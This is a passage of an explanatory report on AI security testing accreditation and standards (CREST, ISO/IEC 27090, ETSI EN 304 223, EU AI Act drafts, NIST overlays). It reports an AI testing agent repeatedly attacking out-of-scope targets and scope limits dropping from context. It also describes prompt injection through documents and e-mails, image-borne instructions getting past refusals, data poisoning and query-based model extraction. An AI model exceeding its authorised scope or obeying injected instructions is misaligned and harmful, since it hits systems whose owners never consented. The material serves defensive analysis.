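A firm could hold CREST's accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing without ever having tested a chatbot. Simpson (2026), who announced the scheme for CREST, says it covers the firm's general governance of AI and its use of AI during tests. *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) lists the first ten accredited firms, including ImmuniWeb, Packetlabs and Closed Door Security.

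The retailer needs a firm with CREST's accreditation for AI testing. Before it existed, buyers had no independent way to check whether a testing firm understood the technology, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that CREST examines a firm's expertise, methods, tools and quality controls, and the evidence behind its conclusions. Firms must be able to test the whole system, including its instructions, document search, memory and tools, and any other system that acts on its outputs. CREST built the scheme on its existing accreditation for penetration testers, in effect siding with Sinha and colleagues about where AI testing belongs.

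Salivio (2026) reports in *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade* that the first four accredited firms are Capture The Bug from New Zealand, Cyberis Reply and CyberLab from the UK, and Swarmnetics from Singapore. A retailer that insisted on the accreditation would exclude many competent testers who have not yet applied, so for now it is better to count it in a firm's favour than to require it.

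Accreditation gives CREST some power over a firm's conduct. Poireault (2026), in *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, quotes CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, as saying that the July scheme, unlike voluntary agreements, falls under CREST's complaints and disciplinary procedures. It is harder to tell how demanding either assessment is. The first ten firms passed within about five weeks of the July launch, perhaps because they had prepared well or because the requirements were easy to meet. CREST wrote both standards with a working group from the industry it accredits, whose members know the work but have some interest in requirements that their own firms can meet. A published failure rate would help buyers more than another list of firms that passed.

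### How AI tools change testers' work

The July scheme responds to a change that has already happened. In research that CREST published in March 2026, 69% of penetration-testing providers already used AI, and 76% had increased their use over the past year. According to CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*, 47% used it to write reports and 44% to scan for vulnerabilities. By contrast, 11 of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them. This doesn't prove that attitudes have changed, because those interviewees were mostly judging harmful content, a different task from scanning a network.

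A later CREST survey covered threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate particular attackers using intelligence about them, often for banks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* that 81% of the 26 providers surveyed had gone beyond experimenting with AI. Most set limits on its use. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question about autonomy let AI run tests by itself, although one commercial provider did. Among all respondents, 92% thought that a tester needs the client's explicit approval before sending its information to an outside AI service, and 62% thought that autonomous testing also requires this approval.

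The sample is small. Even if the 11 regulated firms had been chosen at random, nearly a quarter of all such firms could allow autonomous tests without any of them appearing in the sample. Firms that supervise their AI closely may also have been more willing to answer. The survey is better evidence of what providers consider respectable than of what all of them do.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, measured how using a language model affected testers' results. They recruited 40 people, matched them in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair access to Claude Code, a programming agent, running on the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical simulated network, which had an outer zone open to the internet and internal networks behind it. The researchers also had the same agent attack the network alone.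 They checked every reported finding against the evidence and scored each from 1 point for information only to 8 for complete control of a machine.

| Result | Testers with the model | Testers without it | Model alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Obtained a finding inside the internal networks | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
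| Attacked something out of scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |
| Total out-of-scope actions | 505 | 8 | 73 |

The assisted tester had more findings and a higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs. The average number of high or critical findings rose from 4.1 to 9.4, so the extra findings were not all minor. Because assignment within pairs was random, this is much stronger evidence than a survey of testers' opinions.

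But individual skill still mattered a great deal. The highest score, 158, went to a tester working without the model, while half the unaided testers scored 13 or less. The unaided group also found 16 flaws that the assisted group missed, one of them critical. Yu and colleagues observed that assisted testers tended to converge on similar attack paths, which may explain some of the missed flaws. A client with an important system might therefore want at least one tester to work without the model, or with a different one.

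The model's failure to reach the internal networks without human help is weaker evidence that it needs that help. Seven of the 20 assisted testers also failed, so one failed run would not be surprising even if the model were as good as they were. More capable models also exist, and Yu and colleagues chose theirs partly because it rarely interrupted authorised attacks with safety refusals.

The out-of-scope actions are the most worrying result for a client, because a tester who scans a machine outside the agreed scope may be attacking a company that never gave permission. Four assisted testers accounted for 87% of the 505 actions, but 11 of the other 16 also went out of scope at least once. The groups may differ partly because few unaided testers got far enough into the network to stray. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent working alone never got inside and still went out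 of scope 73 times.

Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience about their use of language models. Of these, 95% had used one for testing in the past year. The researchers circulated the survey in online security communities, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. Among people who mainly used a model for help with small tasks, 6% named breaches of scope or safety limits as one of their most frequent problems, compared with 43% of those who gave it a goal and let it plan the attack. Of all respondents, 85% would keep a person involved even if the model could do all the technical work, most often to control risk.

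The trial suggests that having a person involved is not enough, as all 20 assisted testers had told the model at the start what was in scope. One survey respondent said that such limits can drop out of a model's context when the software compresses the earlier part of a long session, and that a model can break them even while they are still there. The retailer's assistant is unsafe for the same reason when its refund rules exist only in its instructions. The retailer's testers should therefore enforce the scope outside the model, with network rules that block every address the contract does not list.

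## Which bodies write AI security standards, and what force they have

CREST's standards are for firms that test AI. Standards for the AI systems themselves come from committees of national delegates, government agencies, volunteers and an insurance company. Very few of these documents could change the retailer's legal position, though a supplier may list a dozen of them in a brochure.

### How a standard is made

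The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on security threats to AI systems, on 14 October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). The members of both organizations are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. SC 27, the information security subcommittee of their joint committee on information technology, wrote the standard.

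A standard begins as a proposal, which the member countries vote to accept or reject. A working group of experts nominated by the countries then drafts and revises the text, mostly out of public view. When the draft is complete, each national body collects comments in its country and votes. At ISO, the draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The group works through the comments, the countries vote again on a final draft, and ISO publishes it.

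These steps took four years for ISO/IEC 27090. Work began in 2022, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary on the standard. About three years passed before outsiders could comment. The German public had until 9 July 2025 to comment on the ISO/IEC draft, and the first international vote closed the next day. ISO/IEC registered a final draft on 12 March 2026. The steps after the first vote took another 15 months in total.

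The European bodies CEN and CENELEC work in much the same way, and call the public comment stage an enquiry. For a recent draft on quality management, countries had 12 weeks to vote and send comments, according to adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. People in a member country may comment even if they do not belong to its standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation, which takes part in the work.)

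Unlike the other two European bodies, ETSI lets companies join directly and help write its documents, but it needs the national bodies' approval to turn a document into a European Standard. It combines the public comments and the national vote in one procedure, which ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025 for its AI security standard.

### Who votes and who is bound

A country may ignore an ISO standard, but members of CEN and CENELEC must adopt every European Standard unchanged as a national standard. This rule extends beyond the EU because the members include the national bodies of the UK, Switzerland and Türkiye. It binds only the standards bodies, so a business in Germany does not have to follow a standard just because DIN, the German standards body, has adopted it.

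A company can ignore a standard unless a law or contract requires it, but falsely claiming to follow one could get it into trouble with its customers. The table shows the status of the main documents in early December 2026.

| Body | Document | Stage | Who decides | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, subcommittee SC 27 | ISO/IEC 27090 | Published October 2026 | National bodies, one vote each | Voluntary guidance |
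| ETSI | EN 304 223 | Published December 2025 | ETSI's members write it, national bodies vote | Voluntary requirements |
| CEN-CENELEC, committee JTC 21 | prEN 18282 | Draft, after public comment | National bodies | None yet; could later give a legal advantage under the EU AI Act |
| NIST | Control overlays (COSIS) | Concept paper and one outline | NIST, after public comment | None yet |
| NIST | Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft of December 2025 | NIST, after public comment | Voluntary guidance |
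| OWASP | Top 10 lists, AI Testing Guide | Published | Volunteers | None without a contract |
| MITRE | ATLAS | Published, with frequent updates | MITRE, with outside contributors | None without a contract |

ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so it sets no requirements that a company could fail to meet. It describes at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page of advice on each. The retailer could give it to its engineers to read, but it would be of little use as a contract term, because a supplier could reasonably say it had considered the advice and decided not to follow it.

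A separate ISO/IEC subcommittee, SC 42, writes general standards for AI. As of July 2026, it had published 44 and was working on 48 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The unfinished ones include ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI whose Part 7 is to cover red teaming. Specialists still dispute what "red teaming" covers, so an agreed definition would be useful.

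### From a British code to a European standard

ETSI's EN 304 223 began as a voluntary code from the British government. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025, after consulting the public in 2024. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. A technical specification needs no national vote, so ETSI can issue one quickly. National standards bodies then approved the text as a European Standard, which ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025.

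The published standard still mentions the code it came from. ETSI explains that the standard has a category for end-users because "the voluntary Code has placed expectations on Developers" and others to protect them. The standard does not identify the code or include it in its list of 25 references.

The European Standard came 11 months after the British code. ISO took four years, but the two timelines are not quite comparable because ETSI started with a text that others had already written and revised. ETSI's speed suggests that a committee can move quickly when it does not have to agree on a first draft.

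National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish ETSI's EN 304 223 as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and does not allow "must" except in quotations. The requirements apply only to companies that want to claim they meet the standard.

The letters EN mark a European Standard, but not necessarily one that helps a company comply with European law, and buyers can misunderstand this. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, for the standards that support the EU AI Act, although ETSI notes that its "developers" can be "providers" under the Act. A company that follows ETSI's EN 304 223 may well have a more secure system and could use the work as evidence, but it gets no automatic legal benefit.

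### The draft European standard for the AI Act

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The retailer's refund assistant is probably not high-risk, but a model that the retailer used to sift job applications probably would be.

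The EU AI Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve but leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this in practice shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, who have to show that the system does not comply. Companies may comply in some other way, but they then have to prove compliance themselves.

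JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing prEN 18282 as the standard for Article 15(5) ("pr" marks a draft). It covers only the security problems specific to AI and leaves conventional ones to other standards. The enquiry began on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date of 27 August 2025 given in the draft's catalogue entry. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027.

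That date looks realistic. The quality-management standard, EN 18286, finished its enquiry on 22 January 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives its adoption date as 12 July. If prEN 18282 had a 12-week enquiry and then moves at the same speed, it will be ready in mid-January. This assumes that the countries approved the draft and that their comments were no harder to deal with than those on EN 18286.

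A published standard gains legal effect only after the European Commission reviews it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission confirmed, in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that a standard creates no presumption of conformity before then. Digital Policy Alert lists EN 18286 as "in force" from 14 October 2026, but the presumption depends on the date of citation.

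The Commission does not automatically approve what the committee delivers. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Even after a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can object to it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

### The AI Act's new dates

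The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the standards were not ready. According to the law firm CMS, the EU allowed more time because of this delay, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. It amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

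High-risk duties now apply from two later dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as one that screens job applicants
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery

The rest of the timetable changed less. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general date of application remained 2 August 2026. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the amendment as a general pause.

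If prEN 18282 appears on schedule, the Commission will have less than 11 months to review and cite it before the first high-risk duties apply. Companies that wait for the citation could have very little time left to change their systems, while those that start from the draft may have to redo some of the work.

The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards are late or inadequate. Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, describes the delay as an opportunity for the Commission to step in, in the university's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. She wanted it to write the specifications through a more open process than the committee's. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write common specifications but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider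 if the finished standards were not good enough.

### NIST's overlays and profile

US federal agencies choose their security controls from a large NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, writing an overlay involves selecting relevant controls, modifying them, adding guidance and filling in values that the catalogue leaves open. With an overlay for AI, an agency that already uses the catalogue would not have to start again to secure its AI systems.

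NIST plans five overlays, one each for organisations that use generative assistants, organisations that use predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. The retailer's assistant issues refunds by itself, so it would come under the single-agent overlay.

None of the five overlays seems to have got beyond an outline. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models in January 2026, with comments due by 13 February. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed no public draft when it last changed, on 20 October 2026. The outline is for systems like the bank's fraud detector, so the overlay that would suit the retailer does not even have an outline yet.

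In October, NIST changed the name of its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The project still covers ordinary systems, including software that sorts CVs. NIST did not alter documents it had already issued, so a buyer looking for the overlays should search for both names.

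NIST is also writing a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It published a preliminary draft in December 2025 and held a workshop on it the following month. The framework is organised around broad outcomes, such as detecting an attack, while the overlays deal with individual controls, so managers would probably read the profile and engineers the overlays.

### China and Singapore

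China has mandatory national standards, marked GB, and recommended ones, marked GB/T. Its main security standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is a recommended standard. Providers still have good reason to follow it, because public chatbots in China must complete a government registration that includes a security assessment, and regulators had already used an earlier version of the requirements for that purpose.

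The Chinese standard also covers more than its European counterparts. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "security" and "safety", and the requirements cover forbidden content as well as attacks. Suppliers must therefore do a good deal of work unrelated to hacking to meet the standard.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published its Guidelines on Securing AI Systems in October 2024, with a companion guide that collects practical measures. Both are voluntary, and neither is a standard in the strict sense.

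### Industry documents

OWASP and MITRE publish quickly because they don't need countries to vote. Testers use their lists every day, but a company has to follow them only if it agrees to. For example, the retailer could require its testing firm to run all the application tests in OWASP's guide.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an association of cloud companies and their customers, published an AI Controls Matrix in 2025. It contains 243 control objectives, and a customer can use it as a questionnaire for suppliers. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies founded the Coalition for Secure AI in 2024 to share methods and tools. Its papers contain advice written by the industry for itself, which is often good, but following it is voluntary.

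AIUC-1 is a more unusual standard, written for AI agents by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which arranges insurance for them. The company revises it every quarter. An insurer loses money when a system it covers fails, so it has a reason to ask for controls that work. But the company would also lose some customers if its standard were too demanding. AIUC-1 has no legal status, but if insurers begin to require it, it could affect the retailer more than ISO/IEC 27090 does.

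### Who takes part

Most of the argument about representation concerns JTC 21, because its standards can acquire legal effect. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 committee members it counted came from companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). The group's own report, *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), puts civil society's share at 9%. It also reports that business supplied 56% of the experts on the French national committee, 50% on the British and 58% on the Dutch. The national figures may matter more, because the national bodies cast the votes.

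The Commission gave the Ombudsman a very different account. In a questionnaire that the committee sent out in March 2025, more than half the experts were from civil society, public authorities or universities, or were "independents".

Both descriptions could be accurate. An "independent" may be a consultant, and Corporate Europe Observatory says that several apparently separate experts turned out to work for the same large technology companies. The questionnaire's results also depended on who answered it. The campaigners' count of 143 may cover less than half of the committee, which has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

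Outsiders cannot easily find out who employs the committee's experts. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them, and the Commission says it has no record of their employers either. The code of conduct also limits what participants may reveal about one another.

The Commission defends a large role for industry because the work is very technical and companies are the main users of the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) replies that defining bias or fairness is a political choice, which engineers should not make in private. This objection is strong for a standard on bias and somewhat weaker for one on cybersecurity, since a bank and its customers both want thieves kept out. Their interests still differ over cost, because a company that pays for the controls may accept a risk that falls mainly on its customers.

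Companies share control of the standards work with other organisations. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness. The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 after finding no maladministration. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them, but encourages the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

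### Who pays

The experts' employers usually pay for their time, which favors large companies that can spare someone for several years of meetings. A multinational can also send people to several national committees at once.

The EU offsets some of this by giving an average of about €4.2 million a year to the four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups in European standards. That money covers every kind of standard, so only part of it goes towards AI. The Commission admits that these organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

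Individual experts can apply for funding from StandICT.eu, an EU programme that has given more than €7 million to over 900 people, an average of roughly €8,000 each. StandICT.eu's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems (prEN 18282)* lists three recipients in connection with that draft, including two convenors. A grant of this size would cover travel and some working time, but not living expenses for four years.

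Readers also have to pay for some standards. DIN (2026) sells the draft of prEN 18282 from €149.80, and charged from €233.60 for the final draft of ISO/IEC 27090. Anyone can download ETSI, NIST and OWASP documents for free. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has a right of access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law, but the Commission interprets this as excluding drafts and standards it has not yet cited.

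### Overlap between the documents

The bodies that write these documents draw on one another's work. ETSI cites OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST, as well as frameworks from Google, Cisco, Amazon, OpenAI and Nvidia. CEN-CENELEC took its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090. A company that has carried out the measures in one document will therefore have done much of the work required by another.

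The copying is not exact. CEN-CENELEC extended the ISO definition of data poisoning to include tampering with retrieved documents, which NIST classes as prompt injection. A supplier could honestly tell the retailer that it had tested for "data poisoning" without testing the documents that the assistant searches, so contracts should describe the attack and not rely on its name.

Some duplication has a legal cause. The Commission prefers to use international standards where it can, and considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, would satisfy the AI Act's rules on quality management. It decided that the two were based on fundamentally different ideas of risk and had different aims. An organisation that manages AI well for its own purposes may still neglect other people's health, safety or rights, which the Act is meant to protect. CEN and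 CENELEC therefore had to write EN 18286, and companies that had already adopted ISO/IEC 42001 now have a second standard to study.

EN 304 223 is probably the most useful of these documents for the retailer to put in a contract. It is free, and it has definite requirements, which it assigns separately to developers and deployers. OWASP's material is better for planning the tests.

### Whether a four-year process can keep up

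SC 27 started work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time the standard was published, assistants that could spend a company's money were in common use. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* cites the standard as an example of "the tedium and risks of ISO's slow processes" and attributes the delay to the effort of getting everyone to agree on something worth publishing.

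The working group must have kept updating the text after 2022, because the standard covers prompt injection, which hardly anyone had heard of when the project began. Anything researchers learned after the final draft of March 2026 will have to wait for a new edition.

International voting only partly explains why AI security standards take so long to write. Any organisation would be slow to write clear requirements for a technology that keeps changing. NIST needs no votes from other countries, yet more than a year after its concept paper it had not published a draft of any overlay.

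Standards produced quickly can also be out of date. ETSI's standard of December 2025 cites the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, although NIST had published a new edition in March 2025. It also cites a second draft of NIST's risk framework from 2022, alongside the final version. These references do little harm because companies do not have to follow them.

CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up their work for the AI Act. In September 2025 their technical board stopped registering new AI proposals that had no direct link to the Commission's request, according to ETUC. The following month they asked for a small drafting group of experts who were already active to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the final vote on a standard if its enquiry went well. The committee would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's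 *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

This saves months, but it weakens the one stage at which the general public can take part. A consumer group that found a serious gap in a draft might see the draft published anyway and have to wait for a later edition. The loss may be smaller than the October plan implied, because the committee's later timetable included meetings to resolve comments, with strict time limits. Still, critics who want faster standards and those who want more open ones are asking for things that partly conflict.

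The best defence of slow standards is that some requirements rarely need revision. A rule that developers should test a system again after a major update is as sensible now as it was in 2022. A list of effective jailbreaks, however, would be out of date before the national bodies had finished voting on it. The solution is to put the lasting requirements in a formal standard and leave the attacks to catalogues such as ATLAS, which MITRE can revise at any time.

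That solution has a legal difficulty. If a standard required companies to test for everything in the latest OWASP list, OWASP's volunteers could change the companies' obligations without a vote or a public consultation, and a compliant system could suddenly stop complying. ETSI avoids this problem by citing the catalogues only as useful reading, so companies can meet the standard without following them. A company could therefore satisfy EN 304 223 while testing only against old attacks, unless its customer's contract specifies newer ones.

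## What the standards require beyond conventional software security

Most of EN 304 223 would be familiar to anyone who has secured an ordinary website. The European Standard has 13 principles and 72 provisions, the same numbers ETSI (2025) gave when it announced the first version of the text. Of the provisions, 49 contain at least one requirement ("shall") and the other 23 contain only recommendations ("should"). Testing and monitoring, where AI differs a good deal from ordinary software, are covered mostly by recommendations. Four of the six provisions on testing and three of the four on monitoring contain no "shall".

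### What carries over from ordinary software

Any general security standard would cover staff training, asset inventories, access restrictions, supplier checks, incident planning, patching and logging. EN 304 223 has mandatory ("shall") requirements on all of these. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives example measures for each provision of the April 2025 version, and an annex describes security updates as "not specific to AI".

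Other provisions extend existing security requirements to AI. Companies have long had to plan for disasters, and a deployer's plan must now also cover attacks aimed at AI systems (shall). For a chatbot, the guide recommends backing up the system prompts, the documents the system searches and the search index. Threat models should cover poisoning, model inversion and membership inference.

The rule of least privilege, which gives each user only the access a job requires, also applies to the AI system's own permissions on other systems (shall). ETSI suggests listing every connection and permission and asking a security specialist what harm they could do with them. The exercise takes little effort, and the specialist would probably identify the retailer's refund tool as a risk within minutes.

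The table shows the duties with no close equivalent in ordinary software, or with a much wider meaning there.

| Duty | Who has it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Record the source of public training data and when it was collected | Developer | Should |
| Publish hashes of model components that others receive | Developer | Shall |
| Rerun evaluations on released models before using them | Developer and deployer | Shall |
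| Log changes to system prompts | Developer | Should |
| Manage the risk of abilities that the system does not need | Developer | Shall |
| Protect a public interface, for example by limiting queries | Developer | Shall |
| Pass on threats that the developer cannot resolve | Developer to deployer, deployer to users | Shall |
| Retest after a major update | Developer | Should |
| Monitor behaviour and internal states | Developer and deployer | Should |
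| Delete data and configuration securely at the end | Developer and deployer | Shall |

### Training data and model files

A developer that trains a model on public data must document how it obtained the data, where the data came from and how the model uses the data. It should also record at least the source, such as each web page's address, and the date and time of collection (provision 5.2.4-2.1).

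Suppose an attacker buys a lapsed web domain and controls it from 3 to 10 March, and somebody discovers this in September. A developer that recorded the address and collection date of every page can check whether it collected any from that domain during that week. A developer that recorded only the addresses has to suspect every page from the domain, and one that didn't record addresses can't tell whether the attack affected it.

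These records don't prevent poisoning, and ETSI accepts that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". An address and a date don't show what the page contained at the time, so a careful developer would also keep a copy of the text. A developer that finds poisoned pages can go back to an earlier version of the model only if it kept one trained before March. Otherwise it may have to retrain, even for only a few hundred poisoned pages.

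Developers must publish cryptographic hashes for any model components they make available to others (shall). A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly produces a different fingerprint. A company that downloads the finished model can check that it has not been altered by calculating the hash again and comparing it with the published one. For models that anyone can download, ETSI recommends publishing the hash on the developer's own website as well as beside the model, so that an attacker who replaces the file has to change the hash in both places.

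A matching hash shows only that this is the file the developer released. If the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data, it will publish a correct hash of a poisoned model. A company that rents a model never receives the file, so the guide marks this duty "Not applicable" for chatbots built on rented models. The guide offers no substitute, so the retailer has to trust the developer about which model is answering its customers.

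Developers and deployers must also rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use (shall). The published scores may come from a different version of the model, or from tests without the deployer's instructions and tools. ETSI weakens this requirement for chatbots, whose operators may consult external evaluations instead of running their own. Many companies will presumably choose this option, which doesn't retest the model. Even a rerun is unlikely to reveal a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know.

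A deployer may still use a poorly documented model, but it shall justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add protective measures and share the documentation with users. In the guide's example, a company chooses an undocumented fraud-detection model because it raises the fewest false alarms. The company scans the file, tries the model on low-risk cases first, and hires former members of the team that developed it to help with testing, which few companies could do.

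### System prompts, unused abilities and query limits

Editing one sentence of a system prompt can alter an assistant as much as editing its code, but companies may let staff edit prompts without the checks they apply to code. Developers should therefore log changes to prompts and other settings. ETSI recommends recording the date of each change, who made it and a description, with an alert when somebody alters an important prompt. If the retailer's assistant started approving refunds without receipts on Tuesday, the log would show whether somebody had edited its instructions on Monday.

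It is less clear whether the log is optional. An earlier provision uses "shall" to require an audit trail that covers the "lifecycle management" of prompts. A developer probably could not keep such a trail without recording changes, so a cautious company would treat the log as required.

Developers must also manage the risk from abilities a system doesn't need (shall). ETSI gives the example of a model that accepts several types of input in a system that uses only one. The unused inputs give attackers more ways to reach the model. In Microsoft's tests, for example, instructions on an image got past one model's refusals. If a system needs only text, the most reliable remedy is to block images before they reach the model. The model's developer can help by selling separate text-only access.

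Nobody can remove every unneeded ability this way. The retailer can reject images, but it can't switch off the model's ability to translate, write verse or decode disguised instructions, because all of these use ordinary text. Fine-tuning the model or instructing it to refuse such requests may reduce the risk, but attackers can often get around both.

ETSI requires developers that offer a model over the internet to protect it against attacks through that interface. It gives query limits as an example, but these work much better against attacks that need many queries. With a limit of 60 queries a minute per account, an attacker who needed 10 million queries to copy a model would take about 116 days, while an evasion attack that needed 1,000 would take 17 minutes. The attacker copying the model could open 100 accounts and finish in 28 hours, so the developer also has to look for related accounts.

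Developers can also give attackers less information per query. They should check whether outputs let others reconstruct private parts of the model or its training data. For a fraud detector, ETSI suggests replacing exact results with broad risk levels. A thief who changes a payment and sees the score fall from 0.71 to 0.69 knows the change helped, but he learns much less if the answer is "medium" both times. The bank can show the exact score only to its investigators, who may need it.

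### Threats that the developer cannot resolve

Conventional standards are generally based on the assumption that a supplier will eventually repair a flaw. ETSI also covers threats that the developer can't resolve. It requires the developer to tell deployers about them, and deployers to tell their users. It recommends that the warning describe the risk, the possible effects and what the recipient can do.

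Prompt injection is the obvious case, and the guide illustrates it with an application that summarises documents. The operator needs to know that a PDF may contain hostile instructions so that it can add checks. This provision is one of the most useful in the standard, because a deployer that knows the model can be manipulated this way has a reason to restrict what the model can do.

It fits badly with another requirement, that developers and deployers ensure their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks" (shall). This makes more sense if it means the whole system must survive an attack without serious harm, because nobody using a current language model could guarantee that it would withstand every attack. ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a company applies. Under this reading, the retailer could comply by making the payment service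 check every refund, even if the hostile e-mail still misled the model. But the standard doesn't define how much harm is acceptable.

Companies must also check data and inputs and sanitise them, which means removing errors and malicious content (shall). This is fairly easy when a field should contain only a date. For chatbots, ETSI recommends sanitising users' prompts to reduce the risk of prompt injection, but none of the filters Nasr and colleagues tested could do this reliably.

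Deployers choose controls partly by cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance". This is reasonable when the company bears the loss, as the retailer does with a false refund. It is harder to defend when a leak would expose customers' addresses, because the customers had no say in how much risk to tolerate.

### Retesting and monitoring

After a major update, the developer should treat the system as a new version and test its security again. The standard doesn't define "major". In the guide's chatbot example, the update is a move to a new major version of the model, and the company then runs automated tests to see whether its restrictions still work.

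NIST (2026) takes a stricter view, warning in its outline of security controls for predictive AI that even minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. ETSI requires companies to consider the security risks of any new or updated setting (shall), but recommends retesting only after a major change. The retailer could close this gap cheaply by running a short set of attack e-mails after every change and saving the full test for new models.

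A deployer must ("shall") log what the system and its users do, and should analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour. Both the deployer and the developer should monitor performance over time. In the guide's example, a fraud-detection company investigates a 20% jump in fraud signals, finds skewed records in the recent training data, and goes back to an earlier model. A real rise in fraud could also cause such a jump, so a person needs to review the cases before the company blames the model.

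Companies should also monitor a model's internal states where this would help them deal with threats. For example, a fraud detector might rely heavily on the location of each payment. If location suddenly matters less to the model's decisions, somebody may have tampered with the model, or thieves may have learned to disguise their location.

The advice for language models is much vaguer. ETSI mentions hidden layers and attention weights, which are parts of the model's internal calculation, but doesn't specify which values should trigger an alert. It also suggests examining "internal model weights" for critical uses. These are the model's parameters, which normally stay the same between updates, so checking them could reveal that someone had replaced the model but not that a hostile e-mail was fooling it. A developer would have to examine the calculations for each message to detect that, and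 ETSI names no reliable method.

### Disposing of data and models

Before retiring a system, a company must involve the people who control its data and securely delete the relevant data and settings (shall). Ordinary software standards have similar rules for old disks, but machine learning adds a new difficulty because a model can memorise parts of its training data. A company that deletes 10,000 customer e-mails but keeps the model it trained on them may still have some of the customers' details.

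The same difficulty affects an earlier rule that private training data may exist only in the training and development environments (shall). The company can keep the files there, but any data the model has memorised goes into production with the model.

The guide's annex also notes that a company may need to delete a person's data and update the model if that person asks, but it doesn't explain how. The most dependable method is to retrain the model without that data, which may be practical for a small fraud detector but is hardly practical for a large language model for every request.

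The provision on transferring a model is badly worded. Anyone who transfers or shares ownership of a model must involve those in charge of the data and "securely dispose of these assets". Taken literally, this requires a company that shares a model to destroy its own copy. ETSI treats the rule as covering secure transfer or deletion, which is almost certainly the intended meaning.

### The CEN-CENELEC draft

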